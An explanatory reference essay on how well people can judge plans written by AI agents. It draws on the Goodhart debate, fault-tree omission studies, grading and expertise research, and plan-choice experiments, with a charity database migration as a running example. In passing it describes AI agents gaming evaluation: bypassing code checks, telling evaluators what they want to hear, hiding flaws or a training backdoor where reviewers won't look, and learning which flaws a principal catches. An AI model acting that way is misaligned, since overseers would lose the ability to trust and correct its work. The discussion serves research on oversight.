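The principal keeps asking for new plans until one seems sound. The principal catches 75% of flawed plans on the routine job and 94% on the hard job, but an approved plan is still over five times as likely to be flawed on the hard job. A long run of rejections should therefore make a principal more suspicious of the plan that finally passes. These figures assume that the agent starts afresh each time. An agent that learned from the rejections which flaws the principal notices could do worse, even without intending to deceive.

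### Selecting for plans that look good

That last possibility is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises for it. Wentworth and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, debated whether this defeats the case for evaluation. The objection is that choosing plans because they look good also selects for plans that only look good, and that a better judge would still have this problem unless it were almost perfect.

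Suppose one plan in a hundred is misleading in a way that makes it look better than any sound plan. A principal who takes the first plan offered gets a misleading one 1% of the time, but a principal who asks for a hundred plans and picks the best-looking gets a misleading one 63% of the time. This is a problem for Drexler's proposal that models generate diverse plans and critics help choose among them, unless the critics can detect misleading plans that the principal can't.

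But selection doesn't always backfire. Suppose instead that a plan's appeal is its real quality plus an error of judgement, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. Then, on average, half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is real, and picking the best-looking of many plans beats picking at random. The disagreement is partly about which of these two models is more accurate. Christiano answered that the objection is stronger in some fields than in others. The usual worry about Goodhart's law is that hijacking its reward may be easier for a system than doing a hard task, and Christiano didn't think this was much evidence about how hard alignment research is to evaluate.

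Those who think evaluation is easier add that a judge can have help finding flaws. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes a model that writes an entire code base with more subtle bugs than a person could reliably find. If a second model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, the person can confirm the bug fairly easily. Debate between AI systems relies on a similar idea. But confirming every bug on a list doesn't show that the list is complete, and a principal who approves a plan wants to know that nothing important is missing.

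The two sides also drew different lessons from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code. Laypeople can often recognise the trick quickly once shown it, which suggests that confirming a flaw is easy even when finding it is hard. Sceptics answered that nobody would have a list of flaws too subtle to recognise, so their absence from the record proves little. Optimists replied that researchers can still look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. If such cases were common, they would count against the optimists' view.

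### How the gap varies between fields

Wentworth guesses in his post that Christiano regards verification as generally easy. Other participants objected that this confuses being easy with being easier than generation, since judging a refrigerator can be hard and still be much easier than designing one. Christiano says that recognising good work is easier than producing it in nearly every field, but by very different amounts. He considers the gap huge in mathematics, physics and computer science, small where everything depends on complicated judgements, and somewhere in between for alignment research.

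Christiano argues that it is far easier to see that general relativity explains the known observations than to invent it, and that a computer chip is easier to test than to build. He also considers software easier to judge than to write if the judge can use it, get a clear explanation and see good tests. In theoretical computer science, he says, even a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea that they would never have had. This last example supports the view that judging takes less knowledge, but the mediocre researcher has still spent years in the field. It is therefore weaker evidence that a charity director who has never administered a database could judge a proposed decomposition of database work.

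Wentworth thinks evaluation is much easier than generation only in fields where researchers have precisely formulated what they care about, which alignment researchers mostly haven't. Even when a problem is precisely formulated, evaluators can miss errors. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem (that four colours suffice for any map) for eleven years before somebody found the error.

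Authors can also keep to methods they know, while judges have to assess whatever methods a plan uses. These comparisons tend to leave out this advantage. A database administrator planning the charity's migration would use a familiar export tool. If the agent's plan uses an unfamiliar one, the same administrator has to learn about it before approving the plan. The administrator could insist on the familiar tool, but would then be writing part of the plan and taking back some of the specification burden. The advantage of familiarity matters more for experts than for the director, who has no familiar method to use.

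Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, attributes the variation to how people evaluate work in each field. Some fields have a number to improve, such as a model's error in predicting text. Sciences like physics and biology depend more on interpretation, but experiments and mathematics help settle disagreements. In philosophy, long-term forecasting and some political debates, people mostly have to think and argue, and they may never see the answer. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing AI the alignment research that experiments can test, and more worried about the conceptual part.

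One plan can contain all three kinds of question. The charity can count donors in the new database and test the date formats by importing a few gifts. It has to decide by argument whether to write to people who last gave ten years ago, and running the plan once won't show whether the director chose well.

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents do the most measurable kind of alignment research. The agents developed training methods to reduce deception, sycophancy and other failures, and Anthropic scored the results on safety benchmarks. Their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger. This supports Leike's hope for research that people can score, the kind where Carlsmith also expected the fewest difficulties.

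Carlsmith describes several ways for evaluation to fail even when the AI has no hidden aims. The AI may cheat on the test, for instance by bypassing the checks on its code, or tell evaluators what they want to hear. The evaluators may also be unable to judge the result. People who judge a colleague's work can partly rely on evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to do it well. Carlsmith calls this evaluating the process rather than the output, and notes that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. A principal could use an agent's record on jobs with checkable results, but would have to assume that the agent behaves the same way when results are hard to check.

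Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, so honest agents could still produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment. Extra checks may help less than people expect because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, research agents share training data and methods, and human researchers share biases. If three reviewers each miss a certain flaw 10% of the time, all three miss it 0.1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always err together. Three copies of the same agent reviewing a plan may come close to always erring together.

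### Typical cases and the worst undetected flaw

In an exchange about peer review, one side argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing an error carried the death penalty, they said, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The other side replied that if making an error carried the death penalty, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. They said a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to delegate work, even if some fraud goes undetected.

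Both arguments seem right, but they address different questions. Leike and Christiano mostly ask whether evaluation is typically good enough to get useful work out of somebody else. Wentworth mostly asks what flaws remain after evaluation, and whether a single one could ruin the result. One reply to the household examples is that hidden faults in a refrigerator are no reason to avoid buying one, unless you could build a better refrigerator more easily than you could notice the faults. The same reasoning favours letting the agent write the charity's plan, but it gives no assurance that the refusals will survive.

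The two questions become more alike if the agent is trying to deceive. A saboteur can put a flaw where the principal won't look, whereas ordinary mistakes occur all over a plan, including in places the principal will check. Leike concedes that flaws planted by an adversary may be much harder to evaluate, and gives the example of an AI that hides a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would pass the code. Carlsmith thinks people could still use an AI they suspect of scheming for some research, as a dangerous stopgap, but only where they can check the output without relying on the AI's good faith.

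If the agent is honest, the worst flaw matters less when the principal can undo the step that contains it. The charity can repeat a bad export or import as long as it keeps the old database, so a review that catches most problems is good enough for those steps. It can't recall letters it has posted, or recover deleted records without a backup, so the director has reason to demand more evidence for those two steps or bring in someone who knows the old system.

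## Noticing the steps a plan leaves out

A judge can find a wrong step by reading it, but the charity's plan never mentions the missing table of refusals. To notice the gap, the director has to come up with a list of what the migration should carry across and compare the plan with it. Checking a plan for omissions therefore partly involves generating one's own account of what it should contain.

Some omissions become apparent when a reader follows the plan in order. If the agent had forgotten the export, for example, step 3 would import files that no step had created. Following the plan wouldn't reveal that the refusals are missing, because every step runs without them.

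The judge's list can be much shorter than a plan because it doesn't have to put anything in order or explain how to do it. The director could write "donors, gifts, people who asked us not to write" without knowing how the old database stores refusals, and that would be enough to raise the question of where the third group goes. It's harder to know whether people think of such things while looking at somebody else's plan.

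### The car that won't start

A *fault tree* is a diagram engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) tested whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete. The tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch caused.

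Some students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed: starting system, ignition and mischief. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover everything, which was why the tree had a catch-all for other problems. Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to the catch-all. If students who saw the shorter tree had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have attributed 46.8% of failures to the catch-all, but they attributed only 14% to it.

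Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the averages for the two pruned trees and for professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience. The third column below, calculated from those averages, shows what people would have answered if they had ignored the missing branches and scaled the remaining shares up to 100%.

| Group and branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if people ignored the gap | "Other" as estimated | "Other" if people fully allowed for the gap |
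| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students almost completely ignored the gap. Their estimate for the battery rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, which is exactly what scaling up the remaining shares to total 100% would give.

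The mechanics moved about a third of the way from ignoring the gap to fully allowing for it, while students with the same pruned tree moved about 4% of the way. Experience apparently helped, although the groups are too small to say by how much. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as laypeople because the mechanics' catch-all was less than half the size it should have been, but that seems a little harsh given the difference between the groups.

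The mechanics certainly knew that cars have ignition systems. Thirteen of their colleagues who saw the full tree attributed about a quarter of all failures to ignition. This complicates the objection that judging takes the same knowledge as producing, because the mechanics had the knowledge but made too little use of it when they read an incomplete diagram. Although the experiment didn't test this, a mechanic drawing the tree from scratch would be very unlikely to leave out ignition. If so, an expert can miss a gap in somebody else's list that they wouldn't have left in their own.

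A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree rated starting failures, from all causes combined, as less likely than did people who saw the full tree. Removing large sections also had little effect on how complete people judged the diagram to be. Suppose two agents each propose a migration plan, and one lists six risks while the other lists three because it looked less hard. The director may well prefer the second plan because it looks safer.

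Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two branches. *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general account of such effects, in which people judge an event more likely when its description is unpacked into components. "The migration goes wrong" can seem less likely than "the supplier is late, the dates change, gifts go to the wrong donors, or something else goes wrong", though both descriptions cover the same events.

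This also means the full tree isn't a neutral standard. Naming six branches may have inflated their shares at the expense of the catch-all. The figures for how far the catch-all should have risen come from other participants' estimates, not repair records, so they show that the groups' answers are inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth.

### Why the gaps don't come to mind

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the low estimates. Each explanation would call for a different remedy when someone reviews a plan.

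One is *availability*, the tendency to judge something as common if examples come easily to mind. A branch labelled "ignition system" brings ignition faults to mind, but one labelled "all other problems" brings almost nothing. Russo and Kolzow isolated this effect by separately observing which causes people could generate, and concluded that it is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood.

Another is *ambiguity* about where a cause belongs. If the ignition branch is removed, someone might file a faulty ignition switch under the battery or the engine. They haven't forgotten the switch, so they have less reason to raise their estimate for the catch-all. Russo and Kolzow measured this by having people sort causes into categories, and found that ambiguity adds to the problem when a tree's designers can't eliminate it. Plans have the same weakness. The director may remember the refusals and assume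 that "the tables of donors and gifts" includes them.

The last explanation is *credibility*. Readers may assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important, which would justify a small catch-all. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible their cover story was. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but the researchers could trace none of the underestimation to credibility. So warning the director that agents make mistakes may not help much, because a distrustful director still has to think of the refusals. The result may not fully carry over to agents, however, because a principal who has approved fifty good plans from the same agent has a stronger reason to assume the next one is complete than a student has with an unfamiliar diagram.

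If availability is the main explanation, people should do better when they try to think of more causes. By the same reasoning, it should help principals to write down what they expect a plan to contain. It makes sense to do this before reading the plan, since the agent's headings would otherwise influence what comes to mind, but the fault-tree studies described here don't compare lists made before and after reading.

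The advice may work less well for novices. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who generated more reasons for a failure gave the catch-all a smaller share than people who generated fewer. The longer list was harder to produce, and they took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were uncommon. In further experiments, people with little domain knowledge relied on how easily reasons came to them, while people with more relied on the reasons themselves. A director asked for ten things the plan might have missed could think of two, struggle for a third and feel reassured, while a database administrator who thinks of the same two is more likely to check them.

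The same paper found that people with more domain knowledge were less biased, though they still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches. That fits the mechanics' results. It also suggests that making a list works best for people who already know the field, which limits its use as a substitute for that knowledge.

A reviewer who knows how often similar projects fail can allow for omissions without identifying them. Slovic and colleagues report that engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for a new dam, although about one in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled. That rate includes failures from causes nobody had listed. If the charity's director learned that one in ten similar migrations loses data, the director still wouldn't know about the missing table, but would have a good reason to keep the old database for a few months.

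### How far a fault tree resembles a plan

Each cause in a fault tree is enough on its own to stop the car, so leaving one out doesn't make the other branches wrong. Leaving one action out of a plan can ruin it, since the goal may need all of them. But because actions depend on each other, readers may catch some omissions, such as the forgotten export, more often than the car experiments suggest.

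The size of the gap also differs. The researchers removed half of the named branches, which by the students' estimates accounted for 39% of failures in one version and 53% in the other. An agent's plan is more likely to lack a single step, and it seldom ends with a line for "all other steps" to remind the reader that there may be more. However, nobody asked the students to look for gaps, whereas a principal reviewing a plan is supposed to look for them.

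The experiments also measured estimates, but a principal has to accept or reject a plan, so a poor estimate matters only if it changes that decision. Suppose a principal calls in a specialist whenever more than 10% of the possible trouble seems to lie outside the plan. Given the average estimates in the table, all three groups would have called one. With a threshold of 30%, none would have, although all of them should have. The bias therefore does the most harm to principals who tolerate some unlisted risk and think they are within their limit.

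### Reading a document by building something from it

Software requirements documents are closer to plans. They state what a program must do before anyone writes it, and a missing requirement can go unnoticed until somebody needs it. Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* describes the usual way of checking them, in which several reviewers search the document independently, with a checklist or with no set method, and then meet its writers to collect the faults.

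An experiment that Porter and others published in 1995 gave reviewers narrower jobs. One set of instructions dealt with inconsistent data types, another with safety properties and another with ambiguous or missing information. Basili, Green and colleagues report in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* that these reviewers did about 35% better than those using a checklist or no set method, and were no worse at finding defects outside their assignment. The 35% figure covers all defects, not only omissions. Reviewers with a checklist did no better than reviewers without one, which is some evidence that a general list of things to look for can't replace the judge's own thinking.

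Basili and colleagues tested a method in which each reviewer reads as a different user of the document and has to produce something from it. The tester writes tests for every requirement, the designer drafts a high-level design and the user writes a manual. The tester also answers questions, such as whether the document has enough information to write each test and whether a developer could interpret the requirement differently. For example, a tester who has to write down what a cash machine should do when an account is empty will discover if the document leaves this out. Reviewers don't need to suspect a gap in advance, because they get stuck when they need the missing information.

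The participants were professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They searched documents in which the researchers had planted defects, including a 17-page specification of a cash machine with 29 defects and a 16-page specification of a parking garage with 27. Each developer first used NASA's usual technique, then received training in the new one and applied it to a different document. They worked alone, partly because earlier experiments had found that teams lost more defects in review meetings than they gained. The researchers then formed simulated teams, each with one tester, one designer and one user.

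These teams found significantly more of the defects than teams using the usual technique. Since everyone used the new method second, practice may explain some of the improvement. The comparison also combines all types of defects, so it doesn't show how many of the additional defects found were omissions.

Regnell, Runeson and Thelin later found that readers using the three perspectives did not differ significantly in how many defects they found or which ones. They suggest that combining perspectives may give no better coverage than having everyone read from the same one, though they call for further studies. If they are right, the benefit Basili and colleagues measured may come less from the variety of roles than from making each reader build something, and a principal who reviews plans alone might be able to get it too.

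The charity's director could write a test for the finished migration without learning anything about databases. The director would choose a few real donors and state what should happen to each. One gave £50 on 3 April, so the new database should show that amount and date. Another asked for no more letters, so none should be sent, but when the director looks for the step that prevents it, the plan doesn't have one.

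The calculation at the start of this reference assumes that a fifth of the agent's plans are flawed and that a flaw wastes 40 hours. Under those assumptions, spending an extra half hour on such tests saves time overall if it catches just over 6% more of the flawed plans. If a flaw wastes 400 hours, catching about 0.6% more is enough.

The test results still depend on which donors the director picks. Only a donor who shares a number with someone else would expose the fault left by the merger of the two charities, and a director who has forgotten the merger, or joined after it, has no particular reason to choose one.

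## How far judging well depends on being able to do the task

The director can write tests for the migration without being able to carry it out. But Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that in many fields the skills that make someone good at a task are often the same ones that let them recognise good work, their own or anyone else's. Someone who can't write a grammatical sentence, for example, also can't tell whether a sentence is grammatical. If planning is like grammar, people who need an agent to write their plans are the least able to judge them.

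### Grading other people's grammar

Kruger and Dunning gave 84 students at Cornell University a 20-question grammar test. For each question, students had to keep the underlined part of a sentence or pick one of four alternatives. Four to six weeks later, the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter came back and graded five of their classmates' tests by estimating how many answers were right. The last row of the table gives the published totals as an average per test.

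| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own score out of 20 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Own score as the students estimated it | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| Actual rank on the test (percentile) | 10th | 89th |
| Rank as the students estimated it | 61st | 70th |
| Correlation between the grades they gave and the true scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Average error in grading one test, in questions | 3.5 | 1.8 |

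After grading, the students estimated their own rank again. The top quarter raised their estimates, apparently because they had assumed that their classmates did as well as they had. The bottom quarter didn't lower their estimates, even though they had just read better answers than their own.

The weaker students still tended to give better tests higher grades, with a correlation of 0.37. Grammar is also an unfavourable case for the view that judging is easier. To grade an answer, a student has to decide which wording is right, which is the same question the test-taker faced, and there is no way to check a sentence by running it.

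Kruger and Dunning tested whether teaching people a task makes them better judges of it. They gave 140 students ten logic puzzles. Each puzzle showed four cards, and students had to pick the ones they would need to turn over to test a rule. The bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 puzzles but thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then had about ten minutes of training, and everyone marked their own earlier answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students with training marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those without it.

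Someone in that quarter who marked every answer wrong would have scored about 9.7, so the training might only have made people more pessimistic. But the training also led students in the top quarter to raise their estimates of their own scores, which suggests that both groups had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. Ten minutes of training was enough, which is encouraging for principals. However, the training taught people how to solve the puzzles, so the study doesn't show that they could have become good judges without also becoming good solvers.

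### What survives the statistical criticism

The research is best known for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the claim that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. Much of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone guesses they are at the 65th percentile, however good they are. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, then overestimate themselves by about 53 points, while the top quarter, at about the 88th, underestimate themselves by about 23. These results look like Kruger and Dunning's, although neither group has more insight into their own ability than the other.

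This is an example of *regression to the mean*. When two measures are only loosely related, people with extreme scores on one tend to have less extreme scores on the other. *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) explained the Dunning–Kruger pattern by combining regression with people's general tendency to think they are better than average. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, describe a test of this explanation by Katherine Burson and colleagues, who made a quiz harder by requiring very precise answers. People then rated themselves low, so the worst performers were fairly accurate about themselves and the best greatly underestimated themselves.

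In their own experiment, McIntosh and Della Sala had people point at dots flashed on a touchscreen. Inaccurate pointers overestimated their success more than accurate ones. They then gave the inaccurate pointers bigger dots and the accurate ones smaller dots, so that everyone hit about half. The difference in overestimation disappeared, but the inaccurate pointers were still worse at telling their hits from their misses.

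Something similar seems to hold for reasoning. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested people on puzzles about visual patterns and found that poor performers judged their own answers using less information, but used that information as efficiently as anyone else. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* reports that people who knew less weren't overconfident, but their confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right.

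The grading result also holds, because it compares the grades the students gave with other people's true scores and doesn't depend on how the students rated themselves. If anything, regression should have narrowed the gap between the two groups by the time the students came back. But this is a single study with 36 graders.

So a director who knows little about databases may be properly modest and still be a poor judge. A modest director might ask a specialist about every plan. But the director can't save money by asking only about the plans that seem doubtful, because those doubts are a poor guide to which plans are flawed.

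### Knowledge without practice

Kruger and Dunning accept that some people judge well what they can't do. Basketball coaches understand shots they could never make, and art appraisers can assess fine calligraphy without the steady hand to produce it. These people have the knowledge but lack a physical skill. Writing a migration plan takes almost no physical skill, so the director is more like the weak grammar student than like the coach.

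Kruger and Dunning also point out that people don't overestimate themselves when they have no idea how to begin a task, such as translating Slovenian proverbs. When an agent writes in plain English, people may not notice that they lack the knowledge to check its work. The director would know at once that they couldn't check a page of database code, but "Export the tables of donors and gifts" looks like something anybody could check.

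Novices can understand every word of a problem and still misjudge what kind of problem it is. In 1981, the psychologists Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight undergraduates and eight doctoral students in physics to sort textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates sorted by surface features, such as whether a problem involved a spring or a sloping plane. The doctoral students sorted by the principle behind the solution, so they might put a spring problem with a sloping-plane problem because both could be solved using conservation of energy.

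People who judge a plan often compare it with jobs they already know. To the director, the migration may resemble moving files to a new folder, where the main danger is deleting the originals too soon. A database administrator is more likely to think of merging two companies' payrolls, where two people can have the same staff number. Only the second comparison brings the charity's duplicate donor numbers to mind. Sorting problems isn't the same as judging solutions, but Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, expect a similar difference when people evaluate AI answers. They suggest that a novice might judge medical advice by its tone or length, while a clinician would check whether it gets the urgency right. They work on a system that sells the value of expert judgement, and they offer this example as an illustration without testing it.

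However, people often judge meals they couldn't cook and buildings they couldn't design. They do this by trying the result, like the phone buyers in Leike's example. A principal can't try the result of a plan before a trial run.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a better argument that people can judge work they don't practise. They argue that *interactional expertise*, fluency in a specialism's language gained by talking with practitioners for a long time without learning to do the work, can support sound technical judgement. They test for it with an *imitation game*, in which a judge from some group sends written questions to two hidden people, one a real member and the other a pretender, and tries to tell which is which.

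Colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, did well at passing as people with normal colour vision. People with normal vision were much worse at passing as colour-blind. Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, also answered technical questions about their field. Nine of the physicists compared the answers with a colleague's. Seven couldn't tell which were Collins's, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

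Passing as a practitioner isn't quite the same as spotting a bad plan, but it would be hard to answer unfamiliar technical questions convincingly without some judgement. The charity may have someone like this, such as a fundraising manager who has worked beside the database administrator for ten years and knows that refusals have their own table, but has never written a query. But that manager could probably have written a decent plan too, since a plan consists of words. Interactional expertise, which takes years to acquire, shows that a judge needn't be able to *carry out* the work, but not that a judge can manage without the knowledge needed to *plan* it.

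### Expertise in work with agents

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model classified each meaningful decision in the transcripts as the user's or the agent's. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

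The model also rated how much expertise users showed in the task. A session counted as a verified success if the user seemed to have achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. After adjustments for the kind and value of the work, novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users at the intermediate level or above did so in 28% to 33%. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Most of the benefit came from a working grasp of the subject, with little added by mastery.

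A background in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert at the task if they can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice when it mishandles the end of the month. This is encouraging for principals who know their own field and want an agent to do technical work in it.

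We can't separate skill in judging from skill in giving instructions using these figures. The expertise rating depended on how precisely users directed the agent, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. An expert might therefore succeed by writing better instructions, without ever catching a mistake. The measure of success also misses flaws that nobody notices. If the charity's migration lost the refusals but passed its tests and satisfied the director, it would count as a verified success.

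Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, looked more closely at what people understood. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model, with an agent's help, that predicted which employees would leave a firm. Eight counted as experts and twelve as novices, based on how they rated their own data-science skills. The data didn't record who had left, as participants were told in the instructions, so they had to simulate departures.

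The agent tended to make an error called *label leakage*. Suppose it marks everyone who works over 50 hours a week as having left their job, and then trains a model to predict departures from hours worked. The model will be almost perfectly accurate, because it has only learned the agent's own rule. Each step looks reasonable by itself, and the error comes from combining them.

Of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model, 11 built one with this flaw (four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices), and none of the 11 noticed. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were expert data scientists. Experts scored 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the work to several agents and run out of time to review the result. Experts can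 have the relevant knowledge and not apply it, like the mechanics who overlooked missing branches.

Participants also had to improve, without AI help, an AI-written plan for studying which employees had adopted Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The researchers had planted five flaws in the plan. Twelve of the 20 participants objected that it excluded everyone who hadn't used Copilot, which would make it impossible to calculate an adoption rate. Only four questioned a rule that treated any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion. Across all five flaws, participants made 39 of 100 possible catches. Ma and colleagues don't break these counts down by expertise, so the counts show how hard the task was for professionals in general but not how much expertise helped.

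Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did compare people by skill. Each of 36 participants completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks provided. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results:

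| Self-rated skill in Python | Participants | Silent defects resolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. When people missed a defect, they rated their certainty at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. The groups at either end are small, and some defects were far harder to catch than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%. But the trend supports the objection that people who know less about the work catch fewer flaws. Participants could run the code, which someone reading a plan can't do.

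The study also shows that most of the difficulty in judging was in deciding what to check. Participants did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 cases, but they tested a risk specific to the task in only 40. In 35 of those 40, they produced evidence that could expose the defect, and in 30 of those 35 they recognised it.

That decision doesn't always take programming knowledge. In one task, the agent had to calculate a member's balance, and its code ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. An accountant who had never programmed might think of this test sooner than a programmer. Participants also improved from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They can't have learned much Python in between. Some of the gain may come from practice, but the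 improvement suggests that judging well partly depends on learning not to accept a passing check as proof.

### Which checks need a practitioner

The evidence doesn't sort the six checks neatly into two groups. Each has cases that the director could handle and cases that call for someone who knows the work:

| Check | Knowing the goal can be enough when | The judge needs a practitioner's knowledge when |
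| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | A step destroys something that a later step visibly needs | A technical dependency between the steps isn't on the page |
| Correctness of each step | The step is a rule in plain words, such as how to merge duplicates | The step is a database query or a statistical method |
| Fit between steps | A trial run produces a result that the judge can recognise as wrong | The judge has only the plan to go on |
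| Feasibility | The limit is the charity's own budget or deadline | The limit comes from the tools or their permissions |
| Truth of the premises | The plan states a premise about the charity itself | The plan relies on a technical premise without stating it |
| Coverage of the goal | The judge is listing what the result must include | The judge has to know where the old system keeps each item |

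Fit between steps has the strongest claim to need a practitioner, since only two expert data scientists recognised or avoided the circular model.

General expertise in databases isn't enough to judge feasibility and premises. An administrator from outside would probably ask whether each donor number belongs to one person, but wouldn't know about the merger. A long-serving fundraiser might remember the merger but not think to mention it until somebody asked.

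## How well users choose and correct plans written by AI

Most people in the studies of expertise judged finished answers or code. In several recent experiments, people judged plans from language models before anyone carried them out, which is closer to a principal's position.

### Choosing between two plans

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell which of two plans will help them more. They built an interface called Planorama, in which 126 people worked on a pool of 300 questions. Half were maths word problems, and half were trivia questions that required looking up several facts in turn. Four language models wrote the plans, two for each question.

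Most users first saw both plans and picked the one they expected to help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie. The plan with more votes was the *preferred* one. Each user then received one of the two plans at random, regardless of which one they had picked. The steps appeared one at a time, and users had three minutes to find the answer with a calculator or a web search. The researchers recorded whether the first answer was right and how long it took.

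Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would know the answer after using the first. A plan might therefore look good only because stronger users happened to receive it. To correct for this, the researchers used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. Here an item is a question combined with one of its plans. In simplified form, a user with skill θ gets an item of difficulty β right at the first attempt with probability

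1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))),

where γ is how sharply the item separates strong users from weak ones. With γ at 1, a user whose skill exceeds the difficulty by 1 succeeds 73% of the time, and a user whose skill falls short by 1 succeeds 27% of the time. A similar equation links skill and difficulty to the time that correct answers take. The more *helpful* plan is the one with the lower difficulty. Both plans belong to the same question, so the comparison isn't affected by how hard the question is.

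The table shows how often three ways of choosing a plan picked the one that helped users more, with ties counting as half.

| Way of choosing | Maths | Trivia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o preferred when asked which would help a person more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan that worked better for an agent using GPT-4o | 57.3% | 62.7% |

Across all 300 questions, users preferred the more helpful plan 54% of the time. Random guessing would usually score between 44% and 56%, so this isn't clearly better than chance. GPT-4o's overall score of 57.5% probably is better than chance, but its lead over the users is small enough that it could be luck.

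These figures may understate people's ability, because only about eight users followed each plan, which makes the measure of helpfulness noisy. If the measure identified the better plan 80% of the time, someone who picked the better plan 60% of the time would match the measure only 56% of the time, and a perfect judge would match it 80% of the time. The users may have had some ability to choose the better plan, but there is little sign that it was large.

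The majority's favourite plan was no better on average, and personal taste doesn't seem to explain this. Users did about equally well with the plan they had picked and the plan they had rejected, which suggests they didn't know which plan suited them either.

Users preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. In maths they also preferred repetitive wording, and in trivia they preferred plans that reused words from the question. These features and a readability score explained 12% of the variation in preferences for maths and 14% for trivia. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness for maths and about 5% for trivia, where shorter plans did help a little.

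Some differences between plans appeared only when people used them. One question was where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. Users preferred a plan that used a single search, but when one user followed it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page called "Super Smash". The other plan split the work into two searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly. Someone who knew the search tool well might have predicted this, but nothing in the plan indicated it.

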